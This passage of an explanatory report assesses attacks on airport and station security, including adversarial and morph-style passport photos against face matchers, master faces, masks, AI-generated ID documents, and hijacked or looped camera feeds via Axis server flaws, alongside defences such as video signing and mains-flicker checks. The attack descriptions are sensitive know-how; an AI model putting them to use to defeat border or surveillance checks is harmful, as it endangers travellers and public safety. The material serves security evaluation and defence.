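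Blocking all attacks is an encouraging result, but it is informative only if the number of attacks is reported. Thirty blocked attacks would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 10%, and 300 with up to 1%. New injection methods also appear faster than new kinds of paper mask, so a certificate for injection attacks becomes outdated sooner. A certificate may also cover only one version of a product. The evaluation that Persona announced tested its Android software, so it provides no direct evidence about a check that runs in a web browser.

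Rules from ETSI, a European standards body, require biometric testing of qualified trust service providers, the companies whose electronic signatures and certificates have special legal status in the EU. The tests must cover presentation attacks, injection attacks and matcher accuracy, with a deadline of the end of 2026, according to Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*. The deadline does not apply to airport gates, but the same vendors often sell to banks, governments and the travel industry, so stronger products may spread.

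### Generated documents and the 2026 rally

Artificial intelligence has also made it easier to produce a convincing picture of an identity document that never existed. Forging physical cards takes materials, equipment and work on each card, but a generated image is easy to vary, so an attacker can make thousands with different names, portraits and backgrounds. If the attacker uses injection, the picture never has to appear on paper or on a screen.

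Vendors use the same technology to train their defences. Thompson says that Microblink generates more than 100,000 synthetic images a month to test its software against fraud. This should help with fakes that resemble the training set, but experience with morph detectors suggests it may help less with fakes from an unfamiliar generator.

Relying less on a document's appearance is safer. A service can check whether the printed text matches the data in the barcode, although a careful forger can make the two consistent. It can ask the issuing authority whether the licence number, name and portrait belong together. It can also read digitally signed data, such as the data on a passport chip, because a generated picture cannot reproduce the signature. These checks work equally well however realistic the fake looks, but a stolen genuine document would pass them.

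In September 2026, S&T opened applications for an expanded rally that covers document validation, selfie matching and attack detection, and includes a programme for sharing deepfake data, according to Newsroom America's summary of the department's announcement. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the new tests explicitly target AI-generated identity documents and deepfakes. *Inside DHS's RIVR* (Singal, 2026) describes a document test based on genuine and counterfeit cards photographed with smartphones. Good results with counterfeit cards would not show how well a product detects an AI-generated image submitted as a file, because the signs of forgery may be quite different.

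The data sharing could matter as much as the tests. A developer that has seen only its own deepfakes may build a detector that recognises few others. But if the organisers share examples and then test with similar ones, the scores will exaggerate how well the products cope with new methods. The organisers would need to keep some attacks secret, including some made with generators not represented in the shared data.

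### From a phone at home to a staffed gate

TSA supported the earlier demonstration, but an airport gate differs from a phone in most of the ways that affected the results. The phone figures apply most directly to enrolment from home. If an agency let travellers enrol remotely and accepted a fake, the impostor could later arrive at the gate with a record that officers trusted, much as someone with a false FlyCASS entry could have done at a crew lane.

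The document results cannot be applied directly to airport checkpoints. A CAT-2 unit examines the card itself, so a forger must produce a physical object rather than a purely digital fake, whereas the rally's software received only a picture of the card. The 13.8% figure therefore does not show that a similar share of false licences passes at airports. Whether checkpoints do better is not publicly known, because OIG has not published its own results.

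Injection is a smaller danger at the gate because the agency owns the camera, though altered streams from surveillance cameras are a separate problem. Lighting is also easier to control, and a person who fails with a mask cannot quietly try another 50 times. A supervising officer would find a realistic class C mask harder to notice than a phone or a paper mask, and the rally did not test whether officers would spot one.

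The finding about similar impostors is the most likely to hold at an airport, because it depends on the faces rather than the phones. CAT-2 also compares a live face with a licence portrait, and someone who borrows a document will naturally choose a lookalike's. The increase may not be elevenfold with TSA's software and threshold, but a false match rate for random pairs will still understate the risk.

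An officer may catch some of those false matches. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested this with 801 untrained volunteers in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, research sponsored by S&T. They took pairs of different people whom commercial face matchers had scored as highly similar, choosing the most difficult pairs at each of three security settings, and mixed in some genuine pairs. Stricter settings produce fewer false matches, but the volunteers found the remaining ones harder to spot, wrongly accepting 8.5% at the lowest setting and 21% at the highest.

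Because the volunteers judged errors that the software had already made, it is reasonable to multiply the two rates. If software accepts 0.11% of similar impostors and an officer misses 21% of those, about 0.023% get past both. Four matchers had comparable accuracy, but people missed one matcher's errors almost twice as often as another's. A buyer therefore can't tell from accuracy figures alone which matcher's errors are easiest for officers to catch.

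Real officers might do worse than these volunteers. The volunteers weren't told what the software had decided, but an officer at a checkpoint sees that it has found a match and may defer to it. The photos were recent and high-quality, and most people took up to 10 minutes over 12 pairs, far longer than officers have when there is a queue. Three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which encouraged suspicion, while nearly everyone an officer meets is genuine. On the other hand, Edakoth and colleagues chose very difficult pairs, and they expect trained examiners to do better.

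The volunteers' caution also led them to miss a third of the genuine pairs, although these were the correct matches that the software had scored as least similar. An officer who stopped travellers that readily would soon cause long queues, which would be a strong reason to rely on the software instead.

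## Adversarial passport photos and uninvited tests at airports and stations

If an airport relied on face-matching software alone, an impostor would need only a photo that fooled it. In August 2020, the security company McAfee published an experiment with such a photo, an adversarial example that looked like one man to human observers but that a face matcher matched to another. Unlike a morph, which has to resemble both people, the photo had to match the second man only in the software.

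### McAfee's passport photo

Chick (2020), in *Dopple-ganging up on Facial Recognition Systems*, imagined a man on the no-fly list, the US government's list of people it bars from flights. An accomplice with a clean record applies for a passport using an altered picture of himself, and the barred man travels on it. The picture looks like the accomplice to the passport office, but the airport's software matches it to the barred man. The scenario assumes that the barred man has never submitted a passport photo of his own. If he had, an office that checked each new picture against its records might find him.

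Jesse Chick, a student and former McAfee intern, worked on the problem for six months. The team used CycleGAN, an image-generating network from 2017 that learns to turn one kind of picture into another. Its two generators make images, its two discriminators judge whether those images look real, and the generators and discriminators improve by competing with each other. The team trained it on 1,500 video stills of Chick and 1,500 of a colleague, Steve. They checked the results with a face matcher and rejected any fake that did not match the other man. The early fakes had obvious flaws, but after a couple of hundred rounds of training the team judged some good enough for a passport.

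The matcher, an open-source version of Google's 2015 FaceNet, turns a face into 512 numbers. Google's own version was 99.63% accurate on a standard set of photographs, but McAfee measured about 95% accuracy for the version it used. On equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, that could mean accepting one stranger in 20, far too many for a border gate.

McAfee showed the result in three videos, in which Steve played the wanted man, Chick played the accomplice and Sam served as a control.

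| Photo on file | Sam at the camera | Steve at the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine photo of Steve | No match | Match |
| Genuine photo of Chick | No match | No match |
| Altered photo of Chick | No match | Match |

The controls show that the matcher could normally tell Steve from Chick and that the altered photo did not match everybody. But the test involved only one pair of men, and McAfee did not publish the number of attempts or a success rate.

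McAfee did not test any deployed airport system. Chick says the team had no access to one, so it used an ordinary external camera and had to guess how a passport camera processes its pictures. Steve Povolny, who led the research group, made the set-up sound more realistic in HSToday's *How McAfee Researchers Successfully Bypassed Facial Recognition Verification Technology with AI*, calling it "a physical system like those used to verify passport identification in airports". In the trade press, Biometric Update's *McAfee points to a potentially scary problem with facial biometrics* was sceptical, saying the plan needed "as many fortuitous assumptions as a Mission Impossible movie".

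### One picture, two aims

Let a be an ordinary photo of the accomplice, b a photo of the wanted man, and f(x) the template that the matcher computes from a picture x. The attacker wants the x that makes this sum as small as possible:

D(x, a) + λ × ‖f(x) − f(b)‖

The first term, D, measures how different x looks from the accomplice's photo. The second is the distance between the template of x and the wanted man's template, weighted by λ. The best picture is the accomplice's unaltered photo when λ is zero, but may look like the wanted man, or like nobody, when λ is very large. The attack works if some picture between these extremes looks like the accomplice to an official and is close enough to the wanted man's template for the matcher to accept it. In McAfee's version, the discriminators kept the picture realistic and the matcher supplied the second term.

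Such pictures can exist because a template discards most of the image. A colour picture 112 pixels square contains 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 numbers, but its template has only 512, so a great many different pictures must have almost the same template. Training teaches the matcher to assign sensible templates to ordinary photographs, but does not guarantee that it will do so for pictures designed to mislead it.

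How easily an attacker can find an adversarial photo depends on what they know. In a white-box attack, they have the whole model and can calculate how each small change to the picture would move the template. In a black-box attack, they can only submit pictures and see the results, and at a border gate the only result is whether the barrier opens. McAfee had full access to the matcher it used, but called the work "gray box" because this open version stood in for Google's private one. It left black-box attacks for future work.

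An attacker without access to the target matcher can build the picture using another model and hope that it also works on the target, which is called transfer. This is plausible because developers train matchers for the same task on similar photographs, so different matchers tend to represent faces in similar ways.

In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) tested whether a patterned forehead patch designed against one face matcher would also work on another. They designed the patch using only similarity scores from ArcFace, an open matcher, and then tried it on FaceNet. They also tried a plain grey rectangle and a piece of somebody else's forehead. The table gives the share of digital test pairs in which each patch stopped the matcher from recognising the person.

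| Patch | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% |
| Designed pattern | 80.7% | 86.4% |

The pattern transferred well, but most of its success on FaceNet may not have come from its design, since a stranger's forehead was nearly as effective. McAfee's target was also a FaceNet-type matcher, so its result may be less informative about newer ones.

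The forehead patch was also made for an easier task than McAfee's. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) distinguishes dodging, or avoiding recognition, from impersonation, or being recognised as a particular person. Dodging is easier because almost any large change to a template stops it from matching its owner, whereas very few changes make it match a chosen stranger. Dodging can help someone avoid a watchlist camera, but at a passport gate it only gets the traveller sent to an officer.

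### Kneron's tests at working terminals

Kneron, an AI company in San Diego, said in December 2019 that it had fooled facial recognition systems in everyday use. *Airport and Payment Facial Recognition Systems Fooled by Masks and Photos* (Roberts, 2019) reports that Kneron's team got past a self-boarding terminal at Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport, with a photo on a phone screen. The team said the same trick had worked at railway stations in China. In shops in Asia, it used high-quality 3D masks to pay through AliPay and WeChat.

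*Researchers fooled Chinese facial recognition terminals with just a mask* (Peters, 2019) describes footage from China that Kneron showed to The Verge but asked it not to publish. In it, a tester wearing a mask of his own face pays at two shop terminals, then puts his identity card into a station turnstile, which accepts the mask.

The video is decent evidence that the turnstile failed to detect a mask at least once. It is weaker evidence that an impostor could get through, because the tester used his own card and a mask of his own face. A mask made from one man's face may fit another man badly, and the wearer's own eyes would show through any eyeholes. A real impostor would also have needed the victim's card and, at the shops, digits from the victim's phone number. Using his own card and face probably also reduced the tester's legal risk.

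The Schiphol claim is more important for airports but has less support. Peters describes no footage from there, and the published accounts disagree about what happened. Roberts reports a phone photo at a boarding terminal, whereas Holmes (2020), in *Paper Masks Are Fooling Facial Recognition Software*, reports a printed mask at a passport-control gate. Schiphol's passport gates compare a live picture with the photo on the passport's chip, according to Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications. NL Times' *Schiphol again experiments with boarding with facial recognition tech* (2019) described a voluntary trial with the airline Cathay Pacific in which a traveller's face replaced the passport and boarding pass. It is unclear whether Kneron used the terminal in that trial. The location of the test matters because a passport gate that accepted a paper mask would have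 been a failure of border control, which is more serious than a flaw in a boarding trial.

Schiphol, Alipay and WeChat did not answer Roberts's questions. The two payment companies did respond to the claim on 18 December, according to EqualOcean's *3D Printed Masks are Fooling Facial Recognition on Alipay and WeChat Pay*. Alipay said it had asked Kneron for details, but that Kneron had removed the video without providing any. WeChat said it already used several defences against photos, videos and masks. Both promised full compensation for unauthorised face payments. Neither company rebutted the claim, but they could hardly have investigated it without details.

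Kneron had a commercial interest in the result because it was developing its own face recognition. It told The Verge that its components had resisted the same tests. Its chief executive, Albert Liu, said the technology to fix the problem existed and that other firms were "taking shortcuts at the expense of security". Kneron also reported that it could not fool Apple's iPhone X. It attributed this to the phone's depth sensor and said the systems it had fooled used a single ordinary camera. But EqualOcean says both payment companies used 3D recognition. If so, Kneron's explanation is wrong for at least some of the terminals.

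A demonstration with a commercial motive can still be genuine, and a single genuine success proves that an attack is possible, but it does not show how often the attack works. Suppose a terminal accepts a mask 2% of the time. If attempts are independent, a team that tries 100 times has a 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87% chance of at least one success to film. The film would look the same if the terminal accepted the mask every time. Kneron tested working terminals but published no controls. It could have resolved much of this uncertainty by publishing the number of attempts, the make of each terminal and a trial in which a second person wore the mask. McAfee ran controls but had no airport system to test.

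### Attacks on current matchers

Both face matchers and the attacks on them have improved greatly since 2020. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) attacked Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-matching service, at a score threshold of 99 out of 100, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement. They submitted 100 pictures for each enrolled person, used the returned scores to build a fake, and succeeded for 92.8% of the people in a standard set of photographs. When they repeated an earlier method under the same conditions, it succeeded for 0.33%. They also tested their attack on three open matchers that they had not used to build it, with the false match rate set at one in a million, and succeeded between 33% and 89% of the time.

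So a strict threshold works well against ordinary impostors but is a poor defence against this attack. However, the attack needs the similarity scores, which a gate does not show to travellers. The researchers also sent image files directly to the service, without a camera or PAD, and did not attack a working deployment. The fakes looked unlike their targets, so an official would probably reject one as a passport photo. Kim and colleagues found that one change to how a matcher is trained cut the success rate to 0.13%.

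An attacker who sees only acceptances and refusals can do much less. In *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, Paik and Hwang (2026) used "master faces", artificial faces designed to match as many strangers as possible. They spent about $100 on queries to Amazon's public service and never queried the target system for scores. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, and with five attempts allowed, their faces matched 0.046% of people in one test set, compared with 0.007% for randomly chosen faces. In a second set of 10,572 people, their faces matched 0.014%, which is only one or two people, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

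These rates are tiny in 1:1 matching, but the chance of matching somebody grows with the size of the gallery. If an attacker had five attempts with master faces against a gallery of 300 people on one flight, that chance would be 1 − (1 − 0.00046)^300 ≈ 13% at the higher rate and about 4% at the lower one. Random faces would succeed about 2% of the time. The attacker would still have to show the artificial face to a real camera, which Paik and Hwang did not try.

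Physical tests are fewer and smaller. Kaznacheev and colleagues filmed 10 people walking towards a camera while wearing the forehead patch. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames, and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, tested a commercial face-recognition camera whose software they could not inspect. Five volunteers held a phone near the mouth with a pattern on its screen. The two versions of the pattern stopped the camera from recognising them in 48% and 56% of trials, compared with 24% to 28% for older methods. A blank screen had no such effect. This is good evidence that the attack transfers to a real product, but only for avoiding recognition. The researchers told the manufacturer but did not test its proprietary defences.

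*Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) tested impersonation using an old theatrical illusion, in which glass reflects a picture of the target so that it overlaps the attacker's face. A photo on a laptop stood in for the attacker. Three presentation attack detection (PAD) models, set to reject about 1% of genuine presentations, accepted between 80% and 96% of the attack frames. Without the reflection, they had already accepted 90% to 95% of frames, all of which showed the laptop screen. Two of the models rated the frames as more suspicious once the reflection was added. The experiment therefore mainly shows that these models often failed to detect a photo displayed on a laptop.

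The matchers did better. At a false match rate of 1%, 1,000 times looser than one in 100,000, at most 7.3% of frames matched the person in the reflection, and for two of the five matchers none did. Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that using live volunteers would not have changed their conclusions. This is doubtful for PAD in particular, since it is meant to tell live faces from screens.

Presentation attack detection (PAD) makes the most difference against flat pictures. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which prints and replayed videos usually matched more than 90% of the time, and notes that more accurate matchers seemed easier to fool, much as with morphs. By contrast, flat attacks failed against all the phones and tablets in *UiAs* (2026), which covered three models from each of four manufacturers, but realistic 3D masks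 unlocked them 64% of the time on average. Strict matching can help against such masks. In one study of silicone masks of eight people, two commercial matchers stopped the masks at a false acceptance rate of 0.01%.

A worn object can also carry an adversarial pattern. *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes 3D-printed pieces worn on the face that evaded four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. The access-control systems are the most similar to an airport gate, though a gate may have better cameras and someone watching.

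### Gate lighting and the officer's eye

There is now less reason to doubt that a pattern designed on a computer could work under a gate's lights. The forehead patch worked about as well outdoors as indoors, and the phone pattern worked about half the time on an unfamiliar camera. A gate's steady lighting might even help an attacker, who could prepare for it. But those were dodging attacks, and impersonating a chosen person leaves much less room for distortion. Sceptics can also still reasonably object that an officer would notice a pattern on a traveller's forehead.

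Because the face at the gate is real and unaltered, lighting matters less to McAfee's attack and PAD has nothing to detect. However, printing, scanning or compression at the passport office could remove the details in the altered photo that mislead the matcher, and McAfee did not test this.

An officer who compares the traveller's face with the passport is a much better defence. Chick concedes that a person would probably see that McAfee's wanted man and his accomplice were different men. Unlike a morph, an adversarial photo that looks only like the accomplice does nothing to help the wanted man fool a person.

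An automated gate removes that comparison. The supervising officer can see somebody hold up a phone or a sheet of glass, and might notice a mask. But a traveller with an altered passport photo just looks into the camera and the barrier opens, so the officer sees nothing odd. Automation therefore weakens the defence against altered reference photos much more than against things people wear or carry.

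Even so, a smuggler has little reason to choose McAfee's method. Morphs have already got travellers through real gates, and the attacker doesn't need to know which matcher the gate uses. An adversarial photo would be more attractive if the two people looked too different to blend, but it would have to fool an unknown matcher, and the attacker could only find out whether it worked by trying to cross the border.

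Live enrolment at the passport office would stop both attacks. An airport could also run a second, differently built matcher and open the gate only if both agree. If 30% of the adversarial photos that fool the first matcher also fool the second, the second would stop the other 70%. It would do less against morphs. If it had the same false non-match rate as the first but rejected different people, staff would also have to check about twice as many honest travellers by hand.

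## Replaced and altered camera feeds: the 2025 Axis findings

An attacker who controls the video reaching an analytics program can defeat it with footage of an empty corridor, without needing a pattern that confuses the model. The program's results are useful only if its frames are current, none are missing, and all come from the camera named on the operator's screen. An attacker could violate these conditions by replaying last night's recording, cutting ten seconds from the feed, or substituting a stream from a laptop.

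In 2025, researchers showed how an outsider could gain the access needed to interfere with many camera feeds at once. Noam Moshe of the security company Claroty found four flaws in camera-management software from Axis Communications, a large Swedish maker of surveillance cameras. He presented the work on 6 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas.

### Control of the servers and cameras

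A site with hundreds of cameras manages them through central software. Axis Device Manager configures the cameras, and Axis Camera Station lets staff watch their feeds. Claroty's *Turning Camera Surveillance on its Axis* and an official advisory, CISA's *Axis Communications Camera Station Pro, Camera Station, and Device Manager* (2025), describe these causes:

- **Unsafe handling of incoming data:** A message could make the server run the sender's code.
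- **A missing login check:** A fallback connection accepted anonymous users.
- **Unchecked certificates:** The two ends of a connection encrypted their messages but did not verify each other's identity, so somebody in between could impersonate either.
- **Excessive local rights:** Somebody with limited access to the server computer could gain more.

An outsider who could reach a server over the network could take full control of it without a password by combining the missing login check with the unsafe data handling. Axis Communications rated the data-handling flaw 9.0 out of 10. That is arguably too low for the combination, because Axis based the rating on an attacker who can log in and is on the same or a neighbouring network.

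From the server, an attacker could watch feeds, hijack them or shut them down. Moshe's team also installed its own software on the cameras through an ordinary management feature, which required no flaw in the cameras. Claroty demonstrated control of servers and cameras and listed hijacked feeds as a consequence, but it did not describe a test in which it showed a replaced feed to an operator or ran an analytics program on one.

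Internet scans found more than 6,500 servers that exposed the vulnerable service, almost 4,000 of them in the United States. Claroty did not report how many still lacked the patch. The number of cameras at risk is also unclear. Claroty wrote that each server could manage hundreds or thousands of cameras, but its estimate of tens of thousands at risk in total averages no more than about 15 per server.

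Moshe told Security Management that airports are among the users of Axis products (*Latest Disclosure of Camera System Vulnerability Shows Evolution in Security Manufacturer’s Relationship*). Neither he nor Claroty named an airport or station with an exposed server, and CISA listed the affected sectors as commercial facilities and critical manufacturing, not transport.

Axis released patches in May and June 2025, before the agreed disclosure date of 11 July, then reviewed its development process to find out why it had missed the flaws. Wayne Dorris, who manages its cybersecurity programme in the Americas, guessed that fewer customers had installed the patches than should have. According to CISA's advisory, last updated on 22 January 2026, customers with the older Camera Station 5 must move to the Pro version to remove the flaw in local privileges. The patched release of version 5 still has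 that flaw, though it is much less serious than the others.

CISA had received no reports of public exploitation, and Axis Communications' *Security Advisory CVE-2025-30025* (2026) repeated in January that the company knew of none. An intruder who only watched the feeds might have left no sign that operators could notice.

### Earlier demonstrations

Researchers had publicly demonstrated ways to replace live camera pictures long before 2025. *SurFi* (2019) recounts a 2013 demonstration at the Black Hat security conference that used a flaw in a camera's web interface to substitute an innocent-looking image, such as an empty shop or lift. The attacker needed network access to the camera. In 2015, a team at DEF CON, another security conference, looped a live feed by tapping the cable between a camera and the surveillance system without breaking the connection. This attack required physical access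 to the cable but no flaw in the camera's software. *A Study on Smart Online Frame Forging Attacks against Video Surveillance System* (2019) describes a laboratory experiment that masked a live feed with recent quiet footage, using software already running on the small computer that served the camera's video.

Each of these attacks affected one camera or one cable. An attacker who controlled an Axis server could also control every camera it managed, including cameras with overlapping views that an operator might otherwise compare.

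### Why no alert appears

The control room usually gets a warning if somebody unplugs a camera, but a plausible false scene produces no warning because the analytics software is working correctly. As with the false crew record, a more accurate model does not help, because it can only detect intruders who appear in the footage it receives. Even a detector that finds 99% of intruders will miss one in a corridor if it is fed a recording of that corridor empty.

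When false alerts are rare, an operator can infer almost nothing from a camera raising no alerts during a short video loop. If the camera's analytics normally raise two false alerts a day, at random times, the chance of no alert during a ten-minute loop is e^(−2 × 10/1,440), or about 98.6%. Even a whole day without an alert would happen by chance about 14% of the time.

### What each defence can stop

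The value of a defence depends on where the attacker is. The table assumes that a separate, trustworthy computer runs any checks on the video.

| Defence | Attacker on the cable | Attacker on the video server | Attacker inside the camera | Scene staged before the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network separation | Little help | Harder to reach | Harder to reach | No help |
| Authenticated, encrypted stream | Stops replacement | No help | No help | No help |
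| Signed video with a live time check | Reveals replacement | Reveals replacement | May not help | No help |
| Mains flicker or coded lighting | Can reveal old footage | Can reveal old footage | Can reveal old footage | Little help |
| Other sensors | May show a conflict | May show a conflict | May show a conflict | May show a conflict |

**Network separation** would have protected most of the servers Claroty counted against attacks from the internet. CISA advises operators to keep such systems off the internet, put them behind firewalls and isolate them from business networks. For remote access, it recommends a virtual private network but warns that this can also have flaws. Separation does much less against a contractor who can plug into the camera network or an intruder who has already taken over a computer inside it.

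Authentication and encryption protect the connection between camera and server. Axis Communications' *Axis Edge Vault* (2026) describes a certificate that the factory installs in each camera, with its private key in tamper-protected hardware. A device impersonating the camera cannot prove that it holds that key, so a server that checks the certificate will reject the false stream. The check is essential because encryption alone did not protect the systems Claroty targeted. Neither end properly verified the other, so an attacker could sit between them and read or alter the messages. Encryption also ends at the server, where the software has to decrypt the video to analyse it.

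### Signing the video

A signature stays with the video after the video leaves the encrypted connection. The *Media Signing Specification* (2026) from ONVIF, an industry body that sets standards for security equipment, describes a signing method that follows the structure of compressed video. The camera sends one complete frame, I, and then a group of frames that mostly record changes. A hash function, H, turns any data into a short fingerprint that changes if the data change.

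1. The camera computes the fingerprint of the complete frame, a = H(I).
2. For each later frame F in the group, it computes H(a, H(F)), which ties F to that complete frame.
3. It hashes the list of fingerprints into a single value. To this it adds the start and end times, a running counter and the fingerprint of the previous group's complete frame.
4. It signs the result with a private key and inserts the signature into the stream.

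The receiving software repeats the calculation. If somebody has altered a frame, the fingerprints no longer match. The links between groups reveal cuts and reordering. ONVIF recommends splitting groups longer than five seconds, so the software can check live video with little delay.

Old footage is a harder problem, because yesterday's recording still has yesterday's valid signatures. ONVIF's validation steps check the hashes, the order and any missing frames, but do not compare the signed time with the current time. If an attacker switches from live video to an old signed recording, the order check should fail at the join, where the first old group refers to the wrong predecessor, but the groups after it are consistent with each other. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) found a similar weakness in detectors for control systems, which may react only just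 after a replay begins and raise no alarm after that. A control room therefore needs software that compares every signed time with its own clock, so that yesterday's footage would show as 24 hours late in every group.

An attacker can also remove the signatures, which ONVIF acknowledges is easy. The software will then report the video as "not signed" rather than "not authentic". The operator has to know which cameras should sign their video and treat a missing signature from one of them as an alarm, which is difficult at a station with a mix of old and new cameras.

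A signature also cannot show that the scene was real. If somebody puts a photograph or a monitor in front of the lens, the camera will sign the resulting video. A compromised camera may sign false frames too, if the attacker can alter them before they are signed. Axis uses secure boot, which stops a camera from starting with an altered operating system, but Claroty ran its code as an add-on that the camera accepted. Claroty did not report whether such code could change the video before the camera signed it.

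ONVIF's media signing specification guarantees only that nobody has manipulated the video since the device transmitted it. It does not cover changes the camera's own software makes before then. ONVIF's *Media Signing Add-on*, a page of answers for buyers, overstates this guarantee by telling courts that signing proves video unaltered since it left the camera's sensor. Axis already has its own version of signed video. ONVIF (2026) announced a release candidate of the common standard on 26 August and expects to publish the final version at the end of the year.

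### Checking when and where the camera filmed

Some checks examine the picture itself. Random noise makes each live frame slightly different, so an exact repeat suggests a loop. *Video Forgery Detection for Surveillance Cameras* (2025), a review, cites methods for finding duplicated frames and for recognising the noise pattern of a particular camera's sensor. The noise pattern can reveal footage from a different camera, but not a loop of the same camera's footage, because the pattern matches.

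The electricity supply can help show when a video was recorded. Its frequency drifts slightly around 50 or 60 Hz, in the same way across a whole grid, and mains lighting flickers at twice that frequency. When the grid runs at 50.02 Hz, the lights flicker at 100.04 Hz. Software can extract this drift from a recording and compare it with a log of the grid's frequency. Footage from an hour ago should match the log for that time and not the present.

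Wyton and Rehman (2026), in *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI*, tested the idea on recordings with true and false times. They reported AUC, the chance that a method scores a random genuine example above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using the hum in the audio, they reached an AUC of 1.0 on only the 38% of recordings that gave a usable trace, and 0.774 on all 40 recordings in that test.

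Many surveillance cameras record no sound, so the video results are more relevant. The researchers' consistency check wrongly flagged none of 91 genuine recordings, though its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.2%. In a separate test, their video detector found nearly all of the splices and sudden breaks in the flicker, which the join in a loop might also leave. But the researchers had created all of those faults artificially, and they did not test looped surveillance feeds. The method also needs mains lighting and at least about 20 frames a second, and compression weakens the signal.

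Flicker was as prominent in AI-generated clips as in real ones, with an AUC of 0.51. Wyton and Rehman had expected generated video to have no flicker, which would have made it easy to identify. Two AI recreations of a scene from a place with a 50 Hz supply flickered at 60 Hz. Therefore, only a match between the flicker and the grid's log is good evidence that footage is genuine, and an attacker could fake even that match by adding the right flicker for the right time.

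An operator could also use the lighting to detect replaced footage. *Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (2025) describes LED lamps that vary their colours in ways that cameras record but people do not notice. The lamps can put up to 128 bits into a ten-second clip, enough to reveal footage filmed elsewhere. If the operator kept changing the code, old footage from the same room would contain an outdated one. This might be harder in a station with large windows, since daylight would dilute the signal.

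Comparing video with data from other sensors can reveal false footage even when the camera has signed it. *SurFi* used Wi-Fi signals, which people disturb as they move through a room. If the signals indicate movement while the video shows an empty room, something is wrong. The method assumes an open indoor space that the camera covers completely, conditions that few railway stations meet. Operators could make simpler comparisons with equipment they already have. If ticket gates count 40 people entering a concourse that looks empty on camera, staff should check the concourse in person.

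### Detecting generated footage

A detector of AI-generated video would not flag a loop of genuine footage, just as it would not flag an old recording in a remote identity check. Such detectors matter if an attacker invents a scene, perhaps because no suitable recording exists. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 12 teams submitted detectors without seeing the test videos. The organisers used 13 generators and 21 sources of real footage.

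The best team's AUC was 0.93 on unmodified videos and 0.82 after common changes such as compression and resizing. The five leading teams averaged 0.97 when the real videos came from wildlife cameras, which are fixed and unattended like many surveillance cameras, but 0.78 when they came from car dashboard cameras. On synthetic scenes of indoor workplaces and similar spaces, they scored between 0.72 and 0.98.

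They did worst when the organisers played videos on a screen and filmed them again, averaging 0.62. An attacker who put a monitor in front of a surveillance camera would produce similar footage, and signing would not reveal that either.

False alarms make continuous use impractical. At its chosen threshold, the best team's detector flagged 12% of unmodified videos. A station that checked one short clip from each of 500 cameras every minute would check 720,000 clips a day and get about 86,000 false alarms. A rate of 1% would still produce 7,200 a day, and Trapeznikov and colleagues found that no detector worked at false alarm rates below 1%. The software is more useful for examining a few disputed clips after an incident.

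### How camera makers receive reports

In 2015, Axis had no formal way to report flaws, so a researcher who found a serious one in an Axis product had to look for contact details on the company's website. The *Axis Vulnerability management policy* now promises a first response within two working days and an assessment within another ten. Researchers must keep the flaw private for 90 days or until an agreed date. For serious flaws, Axis aims to have a fix no later than four weeks after disclosure. Read literally, this would let attackers learn of a flaw up to four weeks before customers could repair it, but in Claroty's case Axis released the patches before the flaws were disclosed.

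Axis also pays for some reports through a bug bounty for its camera operating system. It started the bounty privately in December 2022 with Bugcrowd, a company that runs such programmes, and opened it to anyone with a Bugcrowd account in September 2024. At that point, Axis offered up to $25,000 and had disclosed 14 flaws found through the programme, more than half of all the flaws it had disclosed since the programme began. By April 2026, the maximum was $50,000 and the programme's total had reached 35, according to Bugcrowd's *How Axis Communications uses crowdsourced security to strengthen IoT product security* (2026). The case study is advertising, and the number of flaws found does not show how many remain. But an Axis product manager said the company had disclosed more flaws in two years than in the previous ten, which suggests that outsiders found flaws its own testers had missed.

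The bounties do not cover everything that can affect a feed. Camera Station Pro has a separate private programme, in which a participant found a flaw that let ordinary users see restricted information, according to Axis Communications' *Security Advisory CVE-2025-12757* (2026). Device Manager, the other type of server that Claroty took over, is in neither programme, so researchers who find flaws there can expect thanks and public credit but no bounty. The disclosure policy excludes attacks that only overload a device, although these could disable a camera at a critical moment. It also excludes flaws in add-ons made by other companies, even though an airport's analytics may run on the camera as such an add-on.

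Under these rules, a researcher can buy an Axis camera and test it at home. At an airport, the most important questions may be whether the operator has installed the patches, separated the networks and turned on signing, but only the operator can authorise tests of the cameras there.

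## Camera analytics in London and Paris stations

Transport for London (TfL), which runs the London Underground, held such tests at Willesden Green station. From October 2022 to September 2023, software analysed the station's live camera footage, and staff and a police officer acted out dangerous events to see whether it would raise an alert. During the 2024 Olympics, the two main rail operators in Paris ran similar software on hundreds of cameras, and an independent committee evaluated the results.

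A trial of this kind can test whether software detects what ordinary passengers do, events that staff stage, and people trying to avoid detection. A good result on one of these tests does not guarantee a good result on the others. A member of staff who stages a fall in an empty station gives the camera an unusually clear view, while somebody who wants to reach the tracks unseen will pick a moment when the view is poor.

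### A year at Willesden Green

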